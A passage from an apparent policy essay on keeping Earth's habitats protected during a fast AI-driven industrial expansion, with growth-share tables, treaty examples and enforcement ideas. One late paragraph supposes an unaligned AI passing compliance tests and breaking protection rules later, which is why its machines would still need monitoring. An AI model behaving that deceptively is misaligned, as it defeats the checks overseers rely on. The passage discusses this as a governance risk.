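| Possible reason for slower growth | Human doubling time | Human share after 10 years | Human share after 20 years |
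|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 99% | 99% |
| Protecting habitats makes mining ten times as expensive | 13 months | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| People consume half of what they produce | 20 months | 86.1% | 27.9% |
| People stop burning fossil fuels | 24 months | 75.6% | 8.8% |

The reasons in the first column come from Binder's figures. Mining makes up about 1% of output, so making it ten times as expensive would raise overall costs by about 9% and slow growth by a similar proportion. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, and at today's production costs, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one, so 24 months is pessimistic.

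On these numbers, people could pay a great deal to keep mines out of rare habitats and lose very little influence. They would lose far more by consuming half of what they produce. Giving up fossil fuels looks most expensive, but that estimate assumes that solar panels and batteries stay as costly to make as they are now. Shulman cited studies that found the most energy-efficient panels in sunny deserts already generate as much energy as was used to make them in about eight months. Any advantage the AI got from burning oil would also be temporary, because cheap reserves would run out once the world economy had grown severalfold, though coal and gas would last much longer.

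The 20-year column is a misleading guide to how much influence humans would lose by sparing Earth. By then the AI alone would be using more energy than the planet receives in sunlight, so most of its industry would have to be in space. Humans would have to expand there too, and protecting forests would no longer slow them down. Their share would depend on how far behind they were when growth moved beyond Earth. If protecting habitats put humans one year behind and they then grew as fast as the AI, they would keep 98% of all resources. If it put them five years behind, they would keep 75.6%.

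Faster growth makes any delay much more harmful. If the AI doubled its resources every month, a one-year delay would put humans 12 doublings behind, and their share would fall from 99% to 2.4%. Humans would therefore lose little influence by sparing Earth if industry doubles about once a year, but they could lose most of it if doubling times shrink to weeks while they still depend on building on Earth. In that case they would need to stop the AI early or get it to accept the same limits.

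Humans also compete with one another. Suppose they consist of 99 equal groups, and 98 of them accept limits that lengthen the doubling time of their resources to two years. The remaining group ignores the limits and doubles its resources every year, as the AI does. After ten years, that group has gone from 1% of the world's resources to almost 20%, and the 98 groups together have about 60%. The other groups would foresee this, and some would probably abandon their limits too.

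National bans could fail for the same reason. Binder expects that if one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another. Even if the United States and China stopped, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. A government that could ignore local objections to a mine would gain the most if other countries took such objections seriously.

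### Limits that bind everyone

If every competitor accepts the same limits, none has to lose its share of influence by sparing Earth. Carlsmith distinguishes between races that everyone would prefer to slow down and races in which one competitor's values make it faster. Coordination can solve the first problem, because everyone gains from a deal. It does not work with what he calls locusts, which want only to consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips is easier to bargain with. If humans were strong enough to enforce a deal, they could compensate it for leaving forests alone, just as they could for leaving Earth its sunlight.

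Antarctica is an encouraging example. In 1991 the governments that run the Antarctic Treaty signed a protocol banning all mining there, and it took effect in 1998. As far as anyone knows, nobody has mined the continent commercially. The ban has no expiry date, but from 2048 any country with a vote under the treaty can call for a review. Lifting the ban would require binding rules on mining, and all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991 would have to ratify the change. But if countries adopted a change and it didn't take effect within three years, any of them could give notice and leave the protocol.

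Countries have given up little so far by obeying the ban on mining in Antarctica, because thick ice and long distances make mining there unprofitable. Robots that worked through the polar winter could make it profitable. Some people already suspect that Russia's surveys of the surrounding seas are a search for oil, though Russia says the work is scientific.

Governments have found it harder to protect places that people already use. In December 2022 nearly all of them agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. In 2024 the UN Environment Programme and IUCN counted 17.6% of land and inland waters as protected, and 8.4% of the sea. Reaching 30% on land would mean protecting another area about the size of Brazil and Australia combined. Much existing protection is also weak, since many marine reserves still allow industrial fishing. The agreement has no penalties for countries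 that fall short, and the United States has never joined the convention behind it.

Even so, the target would constrain a fast-growing economy only slightly. Reserving 30% of the land wouldn't slow industry until it had filled the other 70%. Industry would run out of land log₂(1/0.7), or about half a doubling, sooner than if it could use everything, which is about six months if it doubles every year. By the rule relating area to species, the reserves would keep about 74% of land species if industry destroyed every habitat outside them, and more if governments chose the places with the most unusual species. Reserving half the land would make industry run out a full doubling sooner and would keep about 84% of species.

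### Enforcing limits on a fast-growing economy

Present treaties give countries years to argue about a violation. If inspectors took three months to find an illegal industry that doubled every year, it would have grown by 19%. An industry that doubled every month would be eight times its original size by then, and one that doubled every week would be more than 8,000 times its original size. The parties would therefore have to agree on penalties in advance and be able to apply them within days. They might also have to limit the speed of growth itself.

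Shulman told 80,000 Hours that governments should set up the systems needed for regulation years in advance, including ways to track where advanced AI chips are. He had reasonable hope that countries would not grow as fast as possible, and thought even people who favor rapid progress might accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month. He thought the main obstacle was each country's fear that its rivals would gain a military advantage. Any agreement to protect Earth would have to address that fear too, perhaps by limiting weapons production as well as mining.

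A cap on heat would be one of the easier limits to check, because large industrial sites give off infrared radiation that satellites can measure and owners can't easily hide. Shulman suggested that governments could divide the right to emit heat by population, past economic output, or a mixture of the two. If they capped the heat that industry adds at 0.1% of incoming sunlight, the formula above implies that Earth would warm by about 0.1°C, and people could still use nearly ten times as much energy as they do now. They could use even more if they got it from solar panels at sea, which add little heat, or moved industry into space.

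Governments would need a map of protected sites as well as a heat cap, because a mine can destroy a rare habitat without noticeably warming the planet. Satellites could detect forest clearing within days, but damage underwater or underground is harder to see, so inspectors would need access to the sites.

Penalties would work best while violators still depended on other countries. Governments could refuse to sell them advanced chips or the precision gears that robots need. But Binder's automated economy would need no imports once it could make all its own parts, so trade restrictions would become less effective as it grew. Countries would have to act before it became self-sufficient or be ready to disable the machines.

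Aligned AI systems could make compliance easier. If governments required every AI that runs construction equipment to refuse work on protected land, a company could not clear a forest just by ordering its robots to do it. Rival countries would want to test one another's systems for hidden exceptions. An unaligned AI might pass the test and break the rule later, so countries would still need to monitor the machines it runs.

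Countries with the most forest would give up the most land, and would have a reason to cheat unless the others paid them. A share of the industry in space might be a better payment than a fixed sum, because its value would grow with the economy. Communities living on protected land would also need a share, and a say in how the land may be used.

An authority strong enough to stop any project on Earth could also abuse its power. Carlsmith thought the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, despite this kind of risk. Governments could reduce the risk by giving inspectors a narrow job. Under the Antarctic Treaty, which has no central police force, each voting country can send observers into any other country's stations at any time. Countries could give one another the same right to inspect mines, robot factories and the edges of protected land.
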